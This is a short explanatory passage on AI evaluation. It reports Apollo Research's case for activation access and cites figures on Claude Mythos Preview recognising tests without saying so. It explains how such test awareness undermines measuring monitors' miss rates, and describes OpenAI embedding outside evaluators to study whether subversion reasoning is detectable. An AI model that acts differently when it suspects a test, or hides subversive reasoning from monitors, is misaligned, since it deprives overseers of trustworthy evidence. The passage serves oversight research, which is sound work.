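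Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access to a model's activations because the model may recognise a test without writing this down. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which internal methods found signs of unwritten test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while such awareness appeared in the model's written output in 0.8%. Apollo Research runs such evaluations and so has an interest in wider access, but its argument also applies to tests of monitors. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, evaluators will have few real examples of misbehaviour from which to measure a monitor's miss rate.

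OpenAI has begun to admit outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Their tasks include investigating whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable, and they may publicly explain the limits of their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and Goodfire, but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive pledged in September.
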